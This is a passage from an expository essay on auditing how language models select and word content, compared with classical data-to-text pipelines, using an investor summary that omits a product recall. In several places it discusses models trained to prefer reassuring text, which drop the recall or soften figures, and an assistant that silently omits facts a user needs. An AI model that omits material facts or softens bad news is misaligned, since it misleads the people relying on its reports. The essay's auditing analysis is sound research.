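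None of these experiments edited a list of facts for a data-to-text system. A plan for the quarterly record has only three or four items, all of them true, so the model will probably follow it much more often than the results for agents and edited reasoning suggest. The auditor can easily check this and should do so before treating the plan as an explanation.

### Separate neural modules

Separate steps can give a stronger guarantee. If one call lists facts selected from the record and another writes the summary from that list alone, a recall missing from the list can't appear in the summary unless the model happens to guess it. The auditor can save the list, rerun either step without the other, and supply a different list by hand, as Belz did with SumTime. But the model still works end-to-end within each call, so the auditor can see from the list that the selecting step dropped the recall,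 but not how.

In *Neural data-to-text generation* (2019), Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues made the first systematic comparison between neural pipelines and end-to-end networks. Each input was a set of up to seven facts, such as "Massimo Drago manages the football club AC Cesena". The pipeline used neural networks to order the facts, divide them into sentences, and choose the words and referring expressions. Rules then put the verbs and articles into their correct forms. The pipeline had no content determination stage because the text was supposed to express every fact.

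The researchers built each design with two kinds of network, the older GRU and the Transformer, on which today's language models are based. Two of them then examined a sample of texts without knowing which system had produced each one:

| | GRU pipeline | Transformer pipeline | GRU end to end | Transformer end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All facts present after ordering | 77% | 75% | – | – |
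| All facts present after division into sentences | 73% | 69% | – | – |
| All facts present in the text | 67% | 68% | 47% | 39% |
| Text adds facts | 1% | 8% | 41% | 53% |
| Text keeps the earlier decisions | 81% | 80% | – | – |

The pipelines expressed all the facts much more often, and the table also shows where they dropped facts. In the GRU pipeline, 33% of texts lacked at least one fact, and in 23% of cases a fact had already gone missing in the ordering step, which was only supposed to rearrange the facts. A developer would know to start with that step, but for the end-to-end GRU would know only that 53% of the texts were incomplete.

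About a fifth of the pipeline texts did not follow the order or grouping that earlier modules had chosen. Separate modules therefore don't guarantee that later steps will follow earlier decisions, so an auditor has to compare the plan with the text here too.

These networks were small by today's standards, and their error rates are out of date. The end-to-end networks failed on subjects not in their training data. Given four facts about the songwriter Ace Wilder, both wrote about a test pilot. The pipelines also had trouble with new subjects. Their ordering step matched a human order about 10% of the time, compared with 35% for a random order. UPF-FORGe, a rule-based pipeline, did better than any of the networks, expressing all the facts in 91% of texts and adding no others. In the 2026 experiment by Kochelka and colleagues, however, the largest language models almost never left out a fact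 they had been told to include.

### Which stages the neural modules covered

Faille and colleagues surveyed 12 neural systems from this period that brought back parts of the classical pipeline. Most modelled document structuring. Some wrote out explicit plans, which a person could read and count. Others used latent variables, which are values the network learns during training without labels. In one such system, a restaurant description corresponded to a sequence of numbers, each standing for a type of phrase. A reader could compare two sequences and see that only one included a phrase for the customer rating.

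The other stages got much less attention. Systems given a set of facts skipped content determination because they had to express every fact, and the survey's only good example of a content selector was a system that writes headlines from text. Few systems handled referring expressions separately. Most left word choice to the network, and the same network or a template usually handled surface realisation. Some networks could either generate a word or copy one from the input, and a developer could at least see which option was weighted more heavily at each point.

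So this research made order and grouping the easiest decisions to inspect, but it did little to expose the most important decision in the quarterly record, which is whether to mention the recall. Faille and colleagues also point out that explicit plans need extra labelled data for training, which developers often have to produce with complicated rules for each subject area. Latent variables don't need labels, but someone has to work out what they represent.

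In *Enhancing factualness and controllability of Data-to-Text Generation via data views and constraints*, Thomson, Rebuffel and colleagues controlled the content by giving neural systems a document plan for each basketball report. The plan specified which players and teams to describe and which part of the game or season to draw on. Planning greatly reduced errors in names and numbers and somewhat reduced errors in words. It made no difference to context errors, which makes sense because a list of facts can't control what readers infer from two adjacent sentences.

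Thomson and colleagues suggested a version of Reiter's advice for language models. In their version, other software chooses the facts, a document plan organises them, and the model puts the plan into words, perhaps one sentence at a time. *EpiNarrate* (2026), a system that describes epidemic projections, works similarly. It derives facts from the data and selects the interesting ones before writing. The paper objects to giving a model the data directly because the model then has to decide which comparisons to make, with nothing to ensure that they are valid.

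### Pipelines built from language models

*A Comparative Evaluation of End-to-End and Pipeline Approaches for Summarisation* (Same, Mahamood and Kamath, 2026) repeated the comparison with language models. The models wrote short highlights for online book listings, using each book's description and customer reviews. Each highlight covered either a broad topic, such as the author or the genre, or a narrow one, such as "novels set in Edinburgh". The six open models were GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and Qwen 3 with 8 and 32 billion.

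In the end-to-end design, the model received the description and the reviews and wrote the highlights. The pipeline first removed very short reviews and any whose tone didn't match the customer's score. A small GPT-5 model then assigned the remaining sentences to topics, and the writing model received only the sentences selected for the relevant topic. The writing model and its instructions were otherwise the same in both designs.

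Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared pairs of highlights without knowing which design had produced them. It also checked highlights one at a time against the description and reviews. The preference figures below come from the 2,938 pairs in which it chose a winner:

| | All topics | Broad topics | Narrow topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end text preferred | 62.8% | 65.9% | 51.6% |
| End-to-end text faithful | 73.8% | 69.7% | 87.0% |
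| Pipeline text faithful | 77.4% | 75.6% | 85.3% |

On broad topics, Gemini preferred the end-to-end highlights but found more unsupported claims in them. On narrow topics, the two designs differed little in either respect, perhaps because the relevant material was so limited that both stayed close to it. The pipeline's overall advantage came from fewer pure hallucinations, which Gemini found in 10.1% of the pipeline's highlights and 13.9% of the end-to-end ones. The rates of contradiction were nearly equal. Small models didn't benefit more from the pipeline than large ones, although the researchers had expected them to. Faithfulness depended more on the model than on the design, ranging from 63.2% for the smaller GPT-OSS to 90.1% for the larger Llama.

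The reasons for the preferences are more useful to an auditor than the overall score. Gemini rated 78% of pairs equal in coherence and 62% equal in fluency. Its choices depended mainly on which highlight was more informative and which made the more appealing point about the book. It also usually rated the end-to-end text as closer to the topic. So the pipeline did worse on content selection, the decision it had separated out. Its selector was a small language model, and a better one might reverse the result. The developers could test this by replacing only that step, which they can't do with the end-to-end design.

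Gemini did not penalise omissions. A highlight that reports very little contains few claims that could be wrong, so the pipeline could have gained some of its faithfulness by being vague. That would fit with Gemini rating it less informative. The pipeline's set also contained more unfaithful highlights in total, despite its lower rate, because the researchers assessed 3,674 different highlights from the pipeline and 1,814 from the end-to-end design.

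Same and colleagues did not compare Gemini's verdicts with human ones, and at least one of the verdicts they printed looks wrong. A highlight correctly stated that the novel *Guards! Guards!* follows earlier books such as *The Color of Magic*, but Gemini marked this as a contradiction because it read the highlight as calling the book a prequel. (The highlight's title, which is not in the example, may have contained that mistake.) All the pairs came from 31 books, but the statistical tests treated them as independent, so the margin of about 2 points on the 62.8% is too small. The preference for end-to-end text on broad topics is large enough to hold with a wider margin, but the 3.6-point difference in faithfulness is less certain.

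### Retrieval as a partial document plan

Retrieval separates one step from the rest. Sivaprasad and colleagues compare SumTime with an imagined RAG system that suggests activities to suit the weather, and match the parts as follows:

| Classical stage | Counterpart in a RAG system | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Document planning | Searching for passages and ranking them, with some influence from the prompt | A high relevance score doesn't guarantee that a passage is factually right |
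| Microplanning | The prompt's instructions about style and detail, as the model carries them out | Nobody can separate the prompt's effect from the model's |
| Surface realisation | The language model | The model also makes decisions about content and wording |

They call RAG a "collapsed" pipeline because several of the original stages overlap in it. They also call it a partial reconstruction because it moves some of the content selection back out of the model.

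Suppose the company keeps its quarterly figures, staff reports and recall notices as separate documents. An investor asks how the quarter went, and the system passes the five best-matching passages to the model. If the recall notice ranked sixth, the model never received it, and the auditor can establish this from the search log alone. If the notice ranked third and the summary still leaves out the recall, the auditor can rule out the search as the cause, but the log doesn't show why the recall was left out.

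The comparison with document planning is limited because SumTime's plan determined what the forecast would mention, while a search determines only what the model can read. The model can ignore a retrieved passage or add something it learned in training. Sivaprasad and colleagues acknowledge that the model can add such material, and note that it has no built-in way to reject a passage that is wrong or uncertain.

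The search also selects passages by how close they are in meaning to the query, whereas SumTime's rules picked out the changes in wind that mattered for a marine forecast. A RAG system usually converts its documents into lists of numbers before anyone has asked a question, then compares them with the query. A recall notice full of serial numbers may not be close to "How did the quarter go?", however much it matters to an investor. Sivaprasad and colleagues also describe retrieval as non-deterministic, but many search systems return the same passages every time if the collection and query are fixed, so the mismatch between similarity and importance seems the more lasting problem.

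The mapping is conceptual and was not tested on a working system. An auditor can test part of it the same way as a written plan, by adding the recall notice to the retrieved passages, leaving the question and the other passages unchanged, and counting how many more summaries mention the recall. If the count barely rises, the search was not the main reason for the omission.

### What splitting costs

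Every extra step can introduce errors that later steps inherit. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) makes this criticism of story-generation systems that write an outline first. Inconsistencies in the early steps often spread to the later ones, and a system that treats its outline as fixed has little room to revise the story. Data-to-text systems have the same problem. If the selecting step keeps the new staff figure of 430 and drops the old one of 400, a writing step that receives only the selection can't report the growth and might invent a figure to compare with the 430.

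The developer could let the writing step see the whole record so that it could restore the 400. But the writing step could then also restore the recall after the selecting step had left it out, or ignore the selection altogether, so the list would no longer determine what the summary can mention. As a compromise, the developer could let the writing step see the record but have a program compare each summary with the list and flag any difference for a person to read.

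Separate steps also take more work to build and run. Castro Ferreira and colleagues could train their modules only because an earlier project had labelled the correct order, grouping, wording and references for thousands of texts. A language model needs fewer examples, or none, but the developer still has to write and test instructions for each call, and every call adds cost and delay. This is a small burden for a company that publishes four summaries a year and wants to see where the recall was lost, but it may not be worthwhile for a service that answers millions of questions a day, especially if readers prefer the end-to-end text, as Gemini did.

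## Decisions that cannot be assigned to a stage

A developer who wants to know where the recall disappeared can split the system into steps. An auditor who cannot change the model may still want to say that the fault was in content determination, or that "dipped" was only a word choice. These claims can be wrong even if the auditor has counted everything correctly.

### Outputs do not show which decision came first

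Profit appears in 70 of the 100 summaries, and 42 of those 70 use "dipped". In the pipeline's order, the model first decides to mention profit, with a probability of 0.70, and then picks "dipped", with a probability of 0.60:

0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42

The opposite order fits equally well. Suppose the model settles on "dipped" first, with a probability of 0.42. Any summary in which profit dipped also mentions profit, so the second probability is 1:

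0.42 × 1 = 0.42

The same is true of whole summaries. If *y* is a summary, *c* its content, *w* its wording and *x* the record, then

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*c* | *x*) × P(*w* | *c*, *x*) = P(*w* | *x*) × P(*c* | *w*, *x*)

Both factorisations hold for any probability distribution. One program might toss a weighted coin to decide whether to mention profit, then draw a verb. Another might draw once from a box of ready-made phrases, of which 42% are "profit dipped", 21% are "profit fell", 7% are "profit dropped", and 30% are about something else. The auditor could collect a million summaries from each program and find the same shares.

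The auditor can learn a little more by changing the record. Suppose that moving profit to the top raises its mentions from 70% to 90% of outputs, but "dipped" is still the verb in 60% of those mentions. In the program with the coin, only one number has to change to produce this result. In the program with the box, the shares of all three verbs must rise in exact proportion, to 54%, 27% and 9% of outputs, which would be an odd coincidence. The result would therefore be decent evidence that mentioning profit and choosing its verb are separate decisions. It still wouldn't show which came first, because a program could pick "dipped" before deciding whether to mention profit.

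Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this for tokens in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the same result whether one reveals the tokens forwards, backwards or in any other fixed order. Each factor is the probability of the tokens revealed so far divided by the probability of those revealed one step earlier, so everything cancels except the probability of the full text.

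Trained networks only approximate this. Luo and colleagues trained 27 versions of GPT-2 on neuroscience papers, with the text running forwards for some, backwards for others and in a scrambled order for the rest. The forward and backward models' scores for the same texts correlated above 0.99, although the forward models did slightly better. The models trained on scrambled text did much worse. So some orders are harder to learn, but these results don't show when a trained model determines the content of its output.

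Taguchi (2026) explains in *Reversing the text is not reversing the path* that an auditor can't change the order in which an ordinary language model generates a text without changing the text, because the model writes from left to right. A masked model can fill in the words in any order, so an auditor can compare different orders for the same text. But if all the model's probabilities come from one consistent distribution, every order gives the text the same probability. Any difference between orders therefore measures the model's inconsistency.

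Real masked models can give the same text different probabilities depending on the order in which they fill it in. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that the order changed the probability LLaDA-2.1 gave a text by a factor of up to about 1.6 per token. Taguchi compared left-to-right with right-to-left filling in two masked models on identical texts, and the results favored one order in one model and the opposite order in the other.

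The order of decisions can also differ from the order of the words. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024) gives the example of a line by Hölderlin, "Wie konnten auch Worte meiner durstenden Seele genügen?" (roughly, "How could words ever be enough for my thirsting soul?"). The last word, *genügen*, requires the dative case, and *Seele* is feminine, so the word for "my" has to be *meiner*. To choose *meiner*, a writer must already have some idea of both later words.

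### What interventions add

The best reply is that the order of decisions is hidden in the model's outputs but not in its internal computation. An intervention can show that a piece of information was present and in use by a certain point, as it did for the planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

A successful intervention may not rule out other explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions, such as one that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to try every candidate explanation. They found that several different parts of a network could each reproduce its behaviour perfectly. Two different algorithms, tested as accounts of what one network was doing, also both got perfect scores on the causal test. By analogy, "content first" and "wording first"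 might both pass every intervention an auditor tried. A large language model has far more parts that could match a wrong account by chance, although the wrong account would also have to fit more behaviour.

In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) found a similar problem in three small language models. To answer one two-step question, a model had to identify Simba, the main character of *The Lion King*, before it could reach the correct answer, Scar. When Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons into the two-step run from a run where the question was only who the main character is, the model answered "Simba". Across the three models, this kind of patch made the intermediate answer more probable than the correct one in 28 of 32 cases. Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect.

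Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's answer was less certain, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was more certain. Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results, so the contrast is tentative. If it holds for larger models, content decisions would be harder to audit. When a model mentions the recall in 35 summaries out of 100, the choice is uncertain by definition, and several groups of neurons might each be able to tip it.

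Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how an intervention can mislead. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, which seemed to suggest that they held the answer. But replacing their values with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model needed the neurons to be active, but there was no sign that they held information about a particular capital, such as Paris. An auditor who zeroed some neurons and saw the model stop recalling a fact could wrongly conclude that those neurons stored it.

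Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic answer of requiring only that an explanation predict behaviour and allow someone to change it. That is enough for most audits. A company that wants to know whether the recall will go missing again next quarter needs a reliable prediction, and if two accounts make the same prediction, it can use either.

### Content and wording constrain each other

The pipeline depends on being able to settle content and order before choosing words. In *Conceptual and Linguistic Decisions in Generation* (1984), Danlos argued that no fixed order of decisions works. The example is a program that must report that John shot Mary in the head and that she died. The program can put either event first, use one sentence or two, and make each of the two verbs active, passive with John named, or passive without him. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations, of which Danlos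 judged only 15 acceptable. "Mary was killed. She was shot by John." is acceptable, but "Mary was shot. She was killed by John." is not. A program that made each choice separately could produce an awkward text more than half the time.

The choice of verb can also conflict with the order in which events are told. For a victim who isn't famous, Danlos prefers "murder" to "kill" and prefers to put the shooting before the death. But "John shot Mary in the head. He murdered her." sounds wrong, so the program has to give up either the verb or the order. Danlos found no general rule for deciding which.

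Danlos left aside the question of which facts to include, but Rubinoff, in *Integrating Text Planning and Linguistic Choice Without Abandoning Modularity*, showed that wording affects this too. "John killed him with a gun" and "John shot him dead" report the same event, but the first can be shortened to "John killed him", which omits the gun, and the second to "John shot him", which omits the death. The choice of wording affects which fact the text can easily drop, and a planner with no knowledge of English couldn't make that choice. The second pattern isn't always available, since nobody says "John virused him sick". In one early generator, TEXT, the component meant to handle only language left out the fact that a vessel travels in water whenever it needed an adjective, because the only one it had for this was "water-going".

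Meteer's *Abstract Linguistic Resources for Text Planning* uses the term "generation gap" for the problem that a planner chooses content without checking what the language can express. For example, a writer can say that a battalion with a defensive mission is "defending", but not that one with an offensive mission is "offending". Meteer's remedy was an intermediate level of representation that limits the planner to combinations the language allows.

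Some researchers gave up the division and built integrated generators, in which one component makes nearly all the decisions. Rubinoff thought this lost too much flexibility. In Rubinoff's system, IGEN, the language component proposes several phrasings and attaches notes on what each one leaves out, implies or emphasises. The planner uses the notes to choose one, and can revise its plan if none is good enough.

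The classic defence of the pipeline is practical. In *Has a Consensus NL Generation Architecture Appeared, and is it Psycholinguistically Plausible?*, Reiter accepted that the critics were partly right about language but replied that the systems they proposed were extremely hard to build and debug. A one-way pipeline of *N* modules has *N* − 1 connections, whereas a system that connects every module to every other in both directions has *N*(*N* − 1). With five modules, that is 4 connections against 20. All five applied systems that Reiter examined used a one-way pipeline, even though this conflicted with some of their builders' theories.

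Programmers have good reason to use a pipeline because they can debug it one module at a time, but nobody debugs a network that way during training, so this gives little reason to expect a pipeline inside one. Reiter also argued that evolution favours modules because one part can then change without requiring changes everywhere else. Some people with brain damage can form grammatical sentences but can't organise them into a coherent whole, while others have the reverse problem, which suggests that the brain handles the two tasks separately. Training adjusts all of a network's parameters together, so it may put less pressure on the network to develop separate parts.

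### How far real systems followed the pipeline

Even hand-written systems differed in where they made each decision. Mellish, Scott and colleagues surveyed 19 applied systems in 1998 as part of the RAGS project, and reported the results in *A Reference Architecture for Natural Language Generation Systems* (2006). The systems had between two and seven named modules, and nearly all of them fitted the three-module outline.

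The agreement broke down when the researchers looked at seven smaller tasks. Most systems worked out how the facts related to one another during document planning, as in Reiter and Dale's model, but most also divided the text into sentences at that stage, a task that belongs to microplanning in the model. Systems often chose words in two separate phases. Most tasks could occur in any module or be split between two. The data passed between modules showed no strong pattern either, so a reader who knew only that a system had finished its document plan couldn't tell which decisions it had already made. The survey relied on published descriptions, some of them vague, and Mellish and colleagues put more weight on the overall variety than on the details.

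Reiter noted in 1996 that most applied systems chose their content and organised it in a single step. Reiter and Dale's tasks are therefore best understood as types of decision. A system has to make each type somehow, as Reiter says of neural models, but it needn't have a separate stage for each. An auditor who looks for a microplanning stage in a neural network is assuming a clearer division of tasks than the survey found in programs with readable code.

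The interaction also shows up in finished texts. Suppose some summaries of the quarterly record contain the phrase "profit was hit by a recall". That phrase mentions the recall, puts it in the same sentence as profit, adds a causal link that the record doesn't contain, and uses a strong verb, "hit". The auditor can enter it under content, aggregation and lexical choice without deciding which decision came first.

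With an open model, the auditor can also test the dependence by blocking the words "hit by" during generation. If mentions of the recall fall from 35 to 15, the model was often including the recall because it had a convenient phrase for it. If they stay at 35, the model is using other words to mention it, and the choice of content doesn't depend on that phrase. The auditor could also run the reverse test by requiring the recall in every summary and counting how often "dipped" appears. The interaction makes it hard to assign each decision to a single stage, but an auditor can still measure how strongly one decision depends on another.

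### Open questions have no input record

The auditor could count omissions because the quarterly record listed everything the model might mention. But suppose an investor asks, "What should I check before buying shares in a company that has recalled a product?" Thousands of facts would be true and relevant, and the answer must leave out nearly all of them. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) calls it practically impossible to define the set of facts that such an answer should include. *Beyond Precision* (2026) notes that the question often doesn't specify which facts to include.

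Both papers therefore bring in outside documents. The first compares an answer with a collection of texts, and the second also weights each fact by its relevance and importance. A more direct solution is for people to write a list of facts to check answers against. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes a method from 2003 in which assessors list "nuggets", facts that a reader can mark as present or absent in an answer. They label each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is only good to have.

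This lets the auditor check one fact at a time again and use the same list for every model and every repeated answer. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) also allows "avoid" nuggets, which mark wrong or irrelevant material.

The auditor can no longer say that the model left out something that was in its input. An omission rate now measures how far the answer is from somebody's idea of a good one. An answer that contains four of the five vital facts on one expert's list scores 80%. The same answer scores 50% if another expert lists eight vital facts and it contains only those four.

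The list may also depend on the systems under test. In the evaluation that *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (2025) describes, assessors revised and extended their answers after reading documents that the competing systems had cited. This is fair to a system that finds something the assessors missed, but a system's score can then depend partly on which other systems took part.

A model may also omit a fact because it never learned it. With the quarterly record, the auditor knew that the recall was in the model's input. For an open question, the auditor can ask about the fact separately. If the model gives the fact correctly in 95 of 100 direct answers but includes it in only 10 of 100 answers to the open question, it has almost certainly learned the fact and is omitting it for some other reason.

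The auditor can partly avoid outside standards by pooling the facts from 100 answers to the same question and calculating how often each fact appears. The model can produce every fact in the pool, so these rates describe the model's own behavior. But the pool can't include facts the model never mentions, which may be the most important omissions.

### Preferences that act on every stage at once

If later training has given a model a preference for reassuring text, its summaries might leave out the recall, open with revenue, put the fall in profit in an "although" clause, and describe that fall with the word "dipped". An audit by stages would find four modest habits but could easily miss their common source. The model may never decide to be reassuring during a run, because the preference is in its parameters, which are the same in every run.

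Preferences are much easier to study when they are part of the input, because researchers can delete a stored preference and ask the same question again. They can't do that with a preference that training has built into the model. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) reports that storing a user's preference for short answers can cause an assistant to silently omit facts the user needs for a decision. Two judge models checked each answer against a key without access to what the assistant had remembered. The researchers counted a fact as dropped only if both judges marked it absent, and the omission as silent only if neither judge found any sign that something was missing. The judges agreed on 82% of the facts.

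The auditor can't tell whether the two habits have a common source by checking whether they occur together, because all the summaries come from a model with the same preference. Suppose 45 of the 70 summaries that mention profit leave out the recall. If "dipped" appears in 27 of those 45 and in 15 of the other 25, its share is 60% in both groups, and the two choices look unrelated. But a preference that is equally strong in every run could have raised both rates without creating a correlation between them. If "dipped" instead appeared mostly in the summaries without the recall, the reason could be that a recall fits awkwardly after a mild sentence about profit.

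The best reply is to compare models that differ in the preference. Researchers traced overused words to later training by comparing two versions of one model, and an auditor could test all four habits the same way. If each becomes more common after preference training, that training probably caused them all, though the model might have learned them separately. To test for a shared mechanism, the auditor could steer the model with the difference in activations between reassuring and alarming summaries. If this one change made all four habits more or less common together, they would share at least one internal influence.

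Even then, the auditor might not be able to divide the harm among the stages. Suppose readers see one sentence about profit and guess the size of the fall. These invented figures show how many of them guess less than 8%:

| | "fell" | "dipped" |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence gives the 12% | 5% | 5% |
| Sentence gives no figure | 30% | 80% |

Dropping the figure from "fell 12%" misleads another 25% of readers, and then changing the verb to "dipped" misleads another 50%. In that order, the verb accounts for most of the increase. If the verb changes first, it misleads no additional readers, and dropping the figure accounts for all 75 percentage points. Both calculations are correct, but the remedy doesn't depend on which one is used, because restoring the figure reduces the share of misled readers to 5% with either verb.

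### What is impossible and what is only out of reach

Some decisions can't be assigned to a stage even with better tools. No number of outputs can reveal the order of two decisions, because both orders would produce the same outputs. An open answer omits something only relative to a standard that somebody has to supply, and a joint effect has no single correct division between content and wording. Méloux and colleagues' results on tiny networks also suggest that a more thorough search won't always reduce the possible explanations to one. Their search was already exhaustive, so only stricter criteria could have ruled out more explanations.

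Researchers could close other gaps. They have found internal plans for rhymes, and could use the same methods to study how a model chooses facts from a record. They could also test whether a learned preference has a single representation inside a model. For commercial models, the only obstacle is often getting permission to inspect them.

For each stage, the table has an entry for each of the three strengths of claim. The entries under "What changes the choice" apply only to the records or questions the auditor has tested.

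| Stage | What the texts contain | What changes the choice | Which internal process made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content determination, with an input record | Yes, from inclusion and omission rates | Yes, by reordering or rewording the record | Not yet shown; patching could test it in open models |
| Content determination, for an open question | Additions and omissions only against a chosen standard | Yes, by rewording the question | Not yet shown |
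| Document structuring | Yes, from the order of the facts | Yes, by shuffling the rows or changing the stated purpose | Not yet shown |
| Aggregation | Yes for shared sentences; less reliably for implied relations | Yes, by separating the rows or replacing a fact | Not yet shown |
| Lexical choice | Yes, from the share of each wording | Yes, by changing the figure or comparing model versions | Only in narrow cases, such as rhyme words in a few models |
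| Referring expressions | Yes, from first and later mentions | Yes, by adding a second person with the same name | Not yet shown |
| Surface realisation | Yes, by marking errors of grammar | Yes, by changing the words that the grammar depends on | Only in narrow cases, such as "a" or "an" before a planned word |
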